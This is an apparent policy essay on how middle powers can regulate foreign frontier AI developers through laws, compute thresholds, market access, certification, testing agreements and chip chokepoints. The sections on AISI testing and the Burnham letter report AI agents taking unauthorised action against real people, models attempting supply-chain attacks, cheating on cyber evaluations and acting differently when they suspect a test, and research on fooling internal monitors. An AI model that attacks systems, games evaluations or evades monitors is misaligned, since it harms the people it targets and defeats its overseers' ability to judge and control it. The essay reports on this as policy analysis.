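South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, so its jurisdiction rests on the disputed effects principle as well as on territory. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any of several size thresholds, such as worldwide revenue of a trillion won (roughly $700 million) or an average of a million Korean users a day.

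Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must also identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation.

The highest fine, however, is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. A frontier developer earns that much in seconds or minutes. The law still gives officials a contact inside the country and a right to ask questions. A company that wants contracts with Korean ministries has reasons to answer those questions, but the fine adds almost nothing to them.

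Japan chose a lighter law in 2025. Its AI Promotion Act asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate harmful uses, give guidance and offer advice, but it includes no fines or licensing. The government wanted to encourage companies to develop and use AI, and the law gives developers little reason to keep products out of Japan. However, if a company ignores officials' advice, they cannot penalize it under the Act and must rely on older laws, such as those on privacy or copyright.

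| | EU | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026, with at least a year without fines | 2025 |
| Computing threshold for extra safety duties | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | None |
| Local representative | Required of foreign developers | Required of large foreign companies | Not required |
| Highest fine for a model developer | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 30 million won | None |
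| Power to order a model off the market | Yes | Can order a company to stop a violation | No |

### Britain's route through essential services

Britain has no general AI law, and its government has been reluctant to write one. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who considers this an overstatement, because a copyright owner can sue over unlicensed training but the law does not forbid the training itself. British copyright law also has little bearing on a model that a company trained in California.

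The government chose instead to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. In early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). On 12 October, Narayan told the House of Commons that the government was considering how the bill could guard against loss of control over AI as well as cyberattacks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). One idea was a way to identify and report near misses.

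The government tabled its amendment a week later. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. If a British energy company relied on an American model, or built on a Chinese open-weight one, the law could cover the model's developer too, as a critical supplier.

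Tying the clause to essential services is useful because Britain may struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no British assets, but it has full authority over an energy company that buys the developer's model. If the developer refused to let inspectors test the model, ministers could put pressure on the energy company instead. However, the clause would not cover a model that no essential service uses, even if criminals were using it to attack British hospitals.

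Smith objected that Parliament had little time to examine such broad powers, and expected the debate on Monday 26 October to be its only real chance. She also argued that Britain depends too heavily on American and Chinese models to risk deterring their developers. Her complaint about scrutiny is fair, because the bill began with a different subject and would give ministers wide discretion over foreign companies. Britain's dependence is a reason to choose conditions carefully, but it also explains why the government wants to inspect the models.

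The clause would not bind developers immediately. Detailed regulations and a consultation with industry are to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government also wants to share information abroad only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That would exclude Japan and South Korea, so British inspectors might find a danger that two other middle powers would not hear about through this law.

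*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's protection against dangerous AI and recommends measures to close each. Britain has no legal right to examine a model before release and no power to restrict or halt its deployment. The AI Security Institute "is not a regulator", the committee notes, and depends on companies' consent. Closing these gaps would mean giving a public authority the power to pause a model, a power the EU's AI Office already has within the EU market.

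The committee also wants controls on how companies train models and use them internally, and stronger safeguards before developers release weights, which they can never recall. Britain would find these harder to enforce because, as the committee observes, American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction.

### Whether compute thresholds still catch the leading models

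The EU and South Korea both use the amount of computing used to train a model to identify which models need the most attention. A company can estimate this amount before training starts, and officials can apply the same threshold to every company. When the EU settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 2023, more computing usually meant a more capable model, so the threshold was a reasonable indicator of danger.

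That link has weakened. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. He attributed most of recent years' growth in abilities to better algorithms.

South Korea's threshold would therefore miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models, if Korean officials count operations as Anthropic does. California's SB 53 uses the same number, so it would not require release reports for those models either, and Korean officials who rely on those reports would have less information.

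The EU is better protected. Its threshold of 10²⁵ operations is ten times lower, so it can cover models well under 10²⁶. Kaplan's statement does not show how many of the models fall between the two numbers. The Commission can also designate a capable model below both thresholds on other evidence, and it can change the EU threshold without a new act of the European Parliament.

Better algorithms will keep making any fixed computing threshold less effective. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need fewer than 10²⁵ in a little over two years, which is below even the EU's threshold. Lowering the threshold helps for a while, but it also covers smaller companies whose models pose little danger. David Sacks made this complaint about the American bill with the same threshold.

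A better rule would use computing power to trigger an early review, then use tests of the model's abilities to decide what else is required. A rule could also cover every new general-purpose model, whatever its size, from a company above a certain revenue. Either rule would be harder to administer than a threshold based on computing power alone. Ability tests require skilled examiners and access to the model, so a country that replaces its threshold with tests needs a larger institute to run them.

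### What a market has to be worth

A simple example, with illustrative figures, shows how the size of a market affects a company's choice. A developer has yearly revenue of $50 billion and a profit margin of 40%. A new rule would cost it $1 billion a year to meet. If a market brings in a share *s* of the company's revenue, the yearly profit at stake is:

*s* × $50 billion × 0.4 = *s* × $20 billion

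The company gains by complying if that profit is more than $1 billion, so the market must supply more than 5% of its revenue.

| Who sets the rule | Share of revenue | Profit at stake | Cost of complying | Company's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large market | 20% | $4 billion | $1 billion | Comply |
| One small market | 2% | $0.4 billion | $1 billion | Leave |
| Ten small markets with one shared rule | 20% | $4 billion | $1 billion | Comply |
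| Ten small markets with ten different rules | 20% | $4 billion | $10 billion | Leave all ten |

The last two rows show why small countries should coordinate. Ten of them acting together can match the large market, but only if a company can satisfy them all with the same work. If each government insists on its own tests, the company could refuse to run any of them and not sell its product in any of the ten countries.

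A small country can also copy a rule that a larger market already enforces. If the company has spent its $1 billion on tests for the EU, sending the same results to another government might cost a few million dollars. The small market's $0.4 billion is then more than enough to justify complying. The country gives up some choice over what the rule contains, since any requirement of its own adds to the company's costs.

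Fines deter companies less than the threat of losing the market. At the EU's maximum of 3%, this company would pay $1.5 billion, which is more than a year of compliance would cost. But if it thought it had only an even chance of being caught and paying, the expected fine would be $0.75 billion, less than the cost of complying. An order to withdraw the model would put $4 billion a year at risk. Companies will sometimes treat fines as a business expense if the regulator is unwilling to ban their models.

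The margin in the example probably understates what a market is worth. A developer spends most of its money on research and training, and it saves almost none of that by leaving one country. The profit it gives up is closer to the revenue from customers there minus the cost of running the model for them, which is often more than 40% of that revenue. But a company may reject even a rule that is cheap to follow because it fears that other governments will copy the rule and ask for more. It can also choose something between compliance and exit, such as selling an older model in the strict market.

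A ban also hurts the country that imposes it, because its hospitals and banks may already depend on the model, and the company knows this. Competition between developers makes the threat of a ban more believable. When two companies offer models of similar quality, a country can lose one and keep the other, and the company that leaves loses its customers to a rival. But if all the leading developers refuse the same rule, the country is left with weaker models.

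A developer's incentives change if its home state forbids it to comply. Suppose American law barred the developer from giving foreign officials access to its models, and half of its revenue came from the United States. Breaking that law could put $10 billion of yearly profit at risk, and executives might face prosecution. The ten middle powers together offer $4 billion, so the developer would obey American law and leave their markets.

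Washington could also pressure the host government instead of the company, as it did with Britain over trade. The developer would still gain by complying, but the host would have to weigh its AI rule against, say, tariffs on its car exports. In both cases the main negotiation is between governments. Middle powers can reduce this danger by choosing conditions that a home state has little reason to oppose. Publishing a safety framework reveals few secrets, whereas an inspection of model weights could alarm American security officials.

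### Making the home state's regime the condition

A different kind of condition avoids some of this conflict by judging the home government instead of the company. Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues (2023) propose this in *International Governance of Civilian AI* and call it jurisdictional certification. Governments would agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI, and an international organisation would check whether each country had adopted and enforced them. Participating countries would refuse imports that embody AI from an uncertified country and would not supply that country with specialised AI chips.

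Civil aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN body, audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and the United States can stop a country's airlines from adding flights to the US if it finds their government's supervision inadequate. Inspectors assess each country's aviation authority, so they do not have to examine every aircraft themselves.

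A middle power could gain a lot from this arrangement. It would need only a way to tell whether American officials were doing their job, rather than its own staff inside OpenAI. The home government's inspections could also cover unreleased models, which a host's market rules largely miss. And the US government would have a reason to pass the kind of law its allies want, because American companies would lose sales without one.

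Bank supervision offers the closest precedent. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had its holding company in Luxembourg, its main subsidiaries in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers in London. No single authority supervised the whole group, which helped it hide enormous losses and fraud. Regulators in several countries shut it down in July 1991, and depositors around the world lost access to their savings.

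The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main financial centres, responded in 1992 with minimum standards for international banks, under which a capable home authority should supervise each bank's worldwide business as a whole. A host country could restrict a bank or refuse to let it open if it decided that the bank's home authority did not meet this standard. The United States had already passed a law in December 1991 that generally required such supervision before a foreign bank could open a branch.

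The rule had real effects, but American authorities applied it with some patience. Congress softened it in 1996 so that a bank could qualify if its home government was actively working towards full supervision. The Federal Reserve used that easier test when it allowed the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China to open a New York branch in 2008, and accepted in 2012 that the bank met the full standard. If the United States had insisted on the full standard from the start, it would have kept the bank out and given up its influence over how China improved its supervision.

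The United States has also changed its own security rules, at least modestly, because American companies needed the European market. EU law lets companies send Europeans' personal data abroad freely only if the European Commission finds that the destination protects it adequately. In 2020 the EU's top court struck down the finding for the United States, largely because of American surveillance. President Biden ordered new limits on that surveillance in 2022 and created a special court for complaints, and the Commission approved transfers again in 2023.

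Foreign examiners would find it difficult to certify the American AI regime as it stands in December 2026. The federal testing framework is still secret, so they could not judge it, and Congress may override parts of the state laws. They would also have to decide whether a company in Texas counts as well supervised because it sells in California.

A middle power could deal with this by offering companies a second way to qualify. A developer from a certified country would need no further checks, while one from an uncertified country could submit to outside audits and report incidents directly to the host country. Google could keep selling in South Korea while Congress debated, and it would have a reason to want a federal law that spared it the separate audits. The European Commission's data rules work similarly. A company can use approved contracts when the Commission has not found its home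 country's data protection adequate.

The bank precedent is less encouraging about whether middle powers can insist on conditions. When the Federal Reserve refused a bank, it denied access to New York, a market almost every large bank wanted to enter. In AI, the United States is both the main home state and the largest single market, and a developer that loses one middle power's customers can still sell to Americans. South Korea acting alone could refuse to certify the United States, but the refusal would probably hurt Korean users more than it hurt any American company.

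## The case for testing agreements with safety institutes

A government that would lose too much by shutting a developer out can try to be useful to it instead. Developers want to know how a hostile state or a criminal gang might misuse their models, and governments employ people who study such attackers. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic says that governments bring expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling to this work, and that their feedback improves its defences.

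In exchange, the government can examine a model, often before its public release, and talk to the people who built it. It could not compel much of this, because it cannot enforce its rules outside its own borders. Supporters also hope that good testing will change what people expect of a careful developer. If AISI's method of measuring hacking ability becomes standard, a company that skips it will have to explain why, and the US government will have no foreign regulation to treat as a trade barrier.

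Under this approach, governments develop expertise before they legislate. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, recalled that Britain's early factory laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them until 1833, when it appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison is a good argument for training inspectors early, but the 1833 inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, and AISI has no such right.

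### What Britain's agreements promise

Britain's science department, DSIT, has published memoranda of understanding (written statements of intent) signed by ministers and the chief executives of three frontier developers. Peter Kyle and Dario Amodei signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) in February. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July. In December, Liz Kendall and Demis Hassabis signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which goes furthest on access.

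| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2025 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
| Terms on AISI | Continue joint research on capabilities and security risks | "May include" a new programme for sharing technical information | "Priority technical access" to frontier models, and more exchange of information on progress and risks |
| Duration | None stated | None stated | 36 months |
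| Legally binding | No | No | No |

The third memorandum is with Google LLC of California, so even with DeepMind Britain is relying on the word of an American company.

Testing takes up a small part of each document. The OpenAI memorandum also covers data centres and the use of AI across government. Under its memorandum, DeepMind will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer and try to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. All three documents keep later purchasing decisions formally separate.

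None of the memoranda specifies which version of a model AISI receives, how long before release AISI receives it, or what AISI may publish. A developer can decline to share a model without breaking the law or facing a penalty. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports one such case, in which Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before its release.

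### How a test works

The practical side is clearer from the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, which sets out what testers need from a developer:

- the version that the public will use, with its safeguards
- a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests
- the ability to switch off other safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers
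- fine-tuning access, which lets testers train the model further on a particular task
- discussions with the company's own testers, including their results

If a tester asks the public version of a model how to make a nerve agent and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguard works against that question, but not whether the model could answer it. A criminal who got round the safeguard would get whatever the model can provide, so testers also need a version that doesn't refuse. That version is itself dangerous. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the London defence think tank RUSI, includes a matrix of access levels and their risks. AISI gives each company and each pre-release test a code name, and shares details only with named staff who need them.

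Testing happens before and after release. AISI's 2024 plan had three tiers of testing, and worrying results from a quick test would trigger a slower, more thorough one.

| Tier | Methods | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated questions and tasks across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Some expert testing, with attacks designed for the model | 1–2 weeks |
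| Elevated | Extensive expert testing, sometimes with trials of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

A model that triggered all three could need more than a month of testing, which is a long time when a company has set a launch date. To save time, AISI designs its tests and drafts its reports before the model arrives. It has also considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model. Anthropic describes giving testers access at various stages of development, which leaves more time to fix any problems they find.

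AISI shares its findings with the developer first, ideally before release. It also shares them with national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The public sees only what AISI publishes. AISI wants developers to promise not to record its test questions, because a company that kept them could, even by accident, train its next model to pass the tests.

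### What the tests have found

The AI Security Institute's best-known test is its April 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text, and longer simulations of real attacks. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. It also became the first model to complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result does not show that Mythos could do the same to a well-defended bank.

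A month later AISI tested a newer version, which completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three successes to six on the first simulation could be luck, since three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The Cooling Tower result is harder to attribute to luck, because no model had ever completed that simulation before.

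Repeated testing also lets AISI measure the speed of change. It estimates how quickly the length of hacking task that models can complete on their own is doubling. If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of:

2^(12/*d*)

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time, *d*, at eight months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, or growth of almost six times a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A ministry planning its cyber defences for the next three years needs to know which of these rates to expect, and it could not learn that from a safety framework on a company's website.

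AISI also tests safeguards. By December 2025 these had improved, but testers could still get round those of every system they tried, and the level of protection varied between companies, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an automated method for defeating the best-defended systems, published in February 2026. In July the institute reported on attempts to fool the monitors that frontier companies use internally to watch their own models.

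Testing can cause harm. In 2026, during one of AISI's routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and changed its security. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. Any government that asks for access to dangerous models also has to contain them, and a new institute with a small staff may not be ready to do so.

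### The letter of 29 November

In late November 2026, two AISI directors sent the institute's findings to the British prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development. They wrote that they believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read this passage to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

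The letter said that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Some of the evidence for faster development came from the companies. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026).

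AISI's own tests provide evidence on whether AI can help with oversight. Faisal reports that when AISI had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra review transcripts, the model missed known safety violations in 19% of them. When AISI also showed it the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, it missed them in 51%. That extra information made the checking worse should alarm any company that relies on one AI model to check another.

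Burnham responded with four principles for a G20 agreement during Britain's presidency in 2027:

- People must be able to control AI systems and intervene when something goes wrong.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should check how developers manage risks.
- Governments and developers should aim for the greatest benefit from AI while reducing its dangers.

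The letter was only one of the causes. Burnham had also spoken to Amodei and Hassabis the day before it was dated, and he told the committee that people in the industry had called for intervention. But AISI gave him a technical judgement from his own officials, so he did not have to rely on the companies' account of the danger. The principles do not bind any developer, and their value will depend on what other G20 governments accept.

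### What other countries' institutes do

Japan's institute has a narrower agreement with Anthropic than Britain's does. The October 2025 agreement, announced in Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), covers the exchange of information and best practice on how companies evaluate models. The summary mentions common international standards but not access to models. Japanese officials can therefore learn useful things about how Anthropic tests its models, but they would still need the company's permission to run their own tests before a release.

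South Korea, Canada and Singapore contribute to an international network of institutes, mostly on questions of method. Governments set it up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member, but AISI has tested Chinese open-weight models, which it can do without an agreement with their developers.

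The network met in Seoul in July 2026 as it completed its first guidance on best practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice on choosing tests that fit the question, drawing out a model's full abilities, keeping logs and making results comparable. Making results comparable is difficult. AISI has found that an AI agent's score depends on how much computing power the testers let it use, so two institutes could test the same model honestly and disagree about how dangerous it is.

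Three members also wrote papers on open questions. Singapore's institute looked at how to test a finished product as well as the model underneath it. Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible while holding back details that would help attackers. The French paper advises testers with little time or access to start from the decision their work will inform, then run light tests and go deeper only if those find something. This is sensible for most middle powers, whose institutes will not have AISI's budget.

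Members also run joint exercises, including one in 2025 that tried out methods for testing AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The British and American institutes have gone further, jointly testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release under a 2024 agreement that included sharing access to models. Companies also have a reason to support common methods. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected to the lack of standardisation between the two institutes.

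### Whether one country's tests can serve the others

Some of the benefit spreads without any agreement, because when AISI finds a weakness, the developer can fix it for users everywhere. Warnings can spread almost as easily. After the Mythos evaluation, Liz Kendall told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from AISI, and named France, Germany and Canada as partners (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). In May, Britain agreed to share information on AI capabilities and risks with Australia, which was still setting up its own institute (Australian Government, 2026).

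It would also be impractical for every country to test every model before release. If ten institutes each tested a model for two weeks, one after another, the launch would slip by 20 weeks. Testing at the same time would shorten the delay, but the developer would have to support ten teams and secure each team's access to a version without safeguards. Developers will much prefer one or two trusted testers, and middle powers gain more by improving and sharing those testers' work than by each demanding their own test.

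Relying on another institute's test results has limits, though. AISI cannot share everything it knows, because some details are commercial secrets and others would help attackers. A foreign official may learn that a model is good at hacking without getting the evidence needed to check that conclusion. The tests may also miss local problems. Safeguards that work in English might fail in Korean. A medical product built on a model can also behave differently from the model alone, which is the problem Singapore's paper addresses.

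Countries without access can do part of this work themselves after release. AISI publishes its testing software, Inspect, and a guide to its engineering methods, which it describes as a way to make this work easier for others. A Korean team could use them to run Korean-language tests on the public version of a model. Before release, the team could give AISI its questions to run, or lend it staff. Burnham has said he will open AISI's expertise to other countries, and asking it to include their tests would be a modest way to take up the offer.

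### Whether testers can criticise their hosts

An institute that depends on voluntary access has a reason to go easy on the companies that grant it. Suppose AISI publishes a harsh report on one company's model. The company can send its next model two days before release instead of four weeks, without explaining why. AISI's staff know this when they write. Without being dishonest, they can make a report gentler by choosing a milder word or leaving an awkward finding for a private meeting.

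Other ties add to the worry. The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises that its staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announces joint publications with the company. Government departments may also become large customers of the developers that AISI tests. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, objected that the chair of ARIA, a public research funder, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic. That case does not involve AISI, but it shows how close the British state and AI companies can become.

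AISI's published record is better than this argument would lead one to expect. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Its October study of Mythos 5 also reflected badly on Anthropic. AISI also told the prime minister that current safety techniques have serious limitations, which a timid institute would have avoided doing. But readers cannot tell from published criticism what AISI decided to leave out, so the record suggests that AISI is independent but does not prove it.

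AISI has some protection from pressure by the companies whose models it tests. The state funds it, so unlike a private auditor it does not depend on their fees. It also works with several competing developers, so losing one would hurt its work but not end it. It writes its methods and drafts its reports before seeing a model, which makes it harder for anyone to soften a test once the results are in.

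A fixed rule on publication would help more. An agreement could promise a public summary within, say, 30 days of a model's release, and let the developer remove details that would help attackers, but not ones that would embarrass it. Who decides what to remove matters a lot. Liam Byrne complained to Burnham at the November hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence.

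### Goodwill and the power to stop a release

Critics doubt that testing can rely on developers' goodwill. A developer has the least reason to share a model when it is racing a rival or expects a bad result, which is when other people most need the model tested. Onwurah asked in September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Commons business committee has already recommended a legal right to examine models.

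Supporters reply that developers keep returning because they gain something, and that ministers can make refusal costly by threatening to legislate. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". On the same day, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) assured developers that AISI was "not seeking to mandate requirements". This division of labour makes some sense, since the testers can stay on good terms with companies while ministers keep the threat of legislation. But it works only if companies believe that threat, and Britain's long reluctance to pass an AI law gives them reason to doubt it.

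Even full access would not let AISI stop a release. If its testers found just before a launch that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, they could only warn the company, British ministers and allied governments. The company could then delay the launch, Washington could hold the model back, or the EU could order it off the European market. Good testing can therefore give a middle power influence over a release, but only if the company, Washington or the EU agrees to act.

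A legal veto would need careful design, because tests are much better at revealing danger than at showing safety. If a model breaks into a network during a test, the testers know it can, but if it doesn't, they know only that it failed that time, with those instructions. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young to certify a model as safe, and newer models have made the problem worse. In July 2026, AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra suspected a test in 85% of runs, and a model that behaves better under observation will look safer than it is. A government with a veto could reasonably block a model when a test reveals danger, but it should not treat a pass as proof of safety.

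Tests shortly before release may also come too late. AISI warned in October that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Burnham's suggestion of independent experts inside the companies would deal with this, but placing them in Californian companies would require the companies' consent or an American law.

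## The case for building joint bargaining power first

Diplomacy in Washington, testing agreements and conditions on sales can all fail once a demand becomes burdensome, because the company or its home government may decide that ignoring it is safe. Supporters of a fourth approach want middle powers to first make themselves hard to cut off from frontier AI, and then press for norms.

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that foreign attempts to shape American AI development mostly fail, and that middle powers might influence it again only from a position of strength. Suppose Canada asks a developer to report serious incidents within three days. A developer that only sells subscriptions there can refuse and lose little, but if Canadian dams power a tenth of a developer's computers, its managers will want to know how Canada might respond before they refuse.

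The research group Forethought suggests several ways a country could gain bargaining power. It could build secure data centres with AI companies in return for guaranteed access to their models. It could also use AI so widely that cutting the country off would cost the companies a lot of revenue, or buy shares in the companies once they go public.

Heavy use is the weakest of these, because a cut-off would hurt a small country's hospitals and banks more than the developer. In an interview summarised in Reed's *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), Leicht warns that owning shares in AI companies gives governments a reason not to regulate them.

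### What middle powers control in the chip supply chain

After the US export-control order of June 2026, Judith Dada proposed in *The Economist* that middle powers pool their chokepoints. guywj's *The Future's Not Set* gives her list as Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory, Japanese chip-making equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data, and British talent and security expertise.

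Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and Chatham House points out that only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export them. But ASML buys its optics from Zeiss in Germany and builds key parts of the light source in San Diego, so the Netherlands does not control the whole machine.

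High-bandwidth memory sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's supply, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. Japanese companies lead in several chipmaking materials, including photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which lithography machines print circuit patterns.

US export controls already cover much of this supply. The foreign direct product rules extend them to foreign goods made with American technology, including memory and chip-making equipment. Since December 2024, South Korean companies have needed a US licence to sell high-bandwidth memory to China. The US exempted the Netherlands and Japan from a related rule on chip-making equipment because they already had similar controls.

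Washington can use these rules to stop ASML from supplying a Chinese factory, but not to make it supply an American one. If the Dutch refused such a sale, Washington could still retaliate by withholding the parts from San Diego, and then ASML could not build EUV machines for anyone.

| Asset | Who controls it | How Washington could respond to a threat | Can it target one developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
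| EUV machines | ASML, under Dutch export licences | Withhold American parts | No |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, with Micron as the American rival | Favour Micron, restrict chip-making tools | Barely |
| Photoresist and other materials | Mostly Japanese companies | Pay for new suppliers | No |
| Sites and power for data centres | National and local governments | Refuse licences for the chips | Yes |
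| Public contracts | Governments as buyers | Threaten tariffs | Yes |

### Why a chip threat suits defence better than enforcement

ASML sells to chipmakers such as TSMC in Taiwan, not to OpenAI. TSMC makes processors for Nvidia, which sells them to cloud companies, which rent them to OpenAI. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's shipments because OpenAI had refused an audit, Taiwan would suffer first. Google and Anthropic would then run short of chips too, even if they had passed their own audits.

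The punishment would also be delayed, since the machines already in Taiwan would keep printing chips. ASML could speed it up by withholding spare parts and engineers, but that would hurt Taiwan even more. No developer would believe that the Dutch government would risk a worldwide chip shortage over a late incident report.

Suppliers can also lose a chokepoint by using it. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export licensing for three chip-making chemicals sold to South Korea. Korean factories kept running, and the Korean government paid companies to develop substitutes. By the time Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, its producers had lost Korean business.

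China had more success in October 2025, when it announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that car and weapons makers need. Within a month the United States agreed to suspend a new export rule that China opposed, and China suspended its controls in return. So controlling a chokepoint can change American policy, but China, unlike Japan and South Korea, does not depend on American troops for its defence.

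Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, accepts that chokepoints are normally of limited use but proposes them for one narrow purpose. If Washington stopped chip sales to an allied AI project, the allies would withhold EUV machines, materials and perhaps memory until sales resumed. He calls this a "coercion shield". The allies would be asking Washington only to leave an existing trade alone, and Nvidia would have a reason to lobby for them because it needs those supplies.

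A threat of this kind is more believable because the response matches the offence. The same reasoning could apply to a cut-off from models. The threat would not help much with safety testing or incident reports, because a chip embargo would harm every company when only one had broken the norm.

### Data centres and public contracts

A government can use a data centre to bargain directly with the developer. According to Reed, Leicht would prefer to offer American companies computing capacity in return for parity, meaning that any model sold in the United States is also sold in the host country. Leicht would sign with companies because an unrelated dispute could end a treaty with Washington. If American officials later tried to cut the country off, the companies would lobby to protect their investment.

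The same contract could include a norm. A government could make a power connection conditional on prompt incident reports, or on early access to models for its safety institute. Ordinary contract law would apply, and the developer would have agreed to the term before construction began. The contract would not override an American export order, but only make it more expensive for an American company.

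Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, thinks such deals would leave Europe weaker. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) attacks Leicht's more recent proposal that European manufacturers combine their data and expertise with American models. She argues that the American companies would control the combined system and keep the profits, and that Europe's dependence on them would spread from cloud services to manufacturing.

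Her objection is strong for industrial data, which a factory cannot take back once a developer has learned from it, but weaker for a lease on land and power, which the host can decline to renew. It still shows why the terms matter more than the size of the investment.

Public contracts are the most precise tool, because a ministry can require a safety framework from one supplier and stop paying if the supplier breaks it. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on services, works and supplies, or 13.6% of the bloc's output, according to Brookings. Very little of that goes on AI, so the total is a better measure of how much governments buy in general than of their current leverage over OpenAI.

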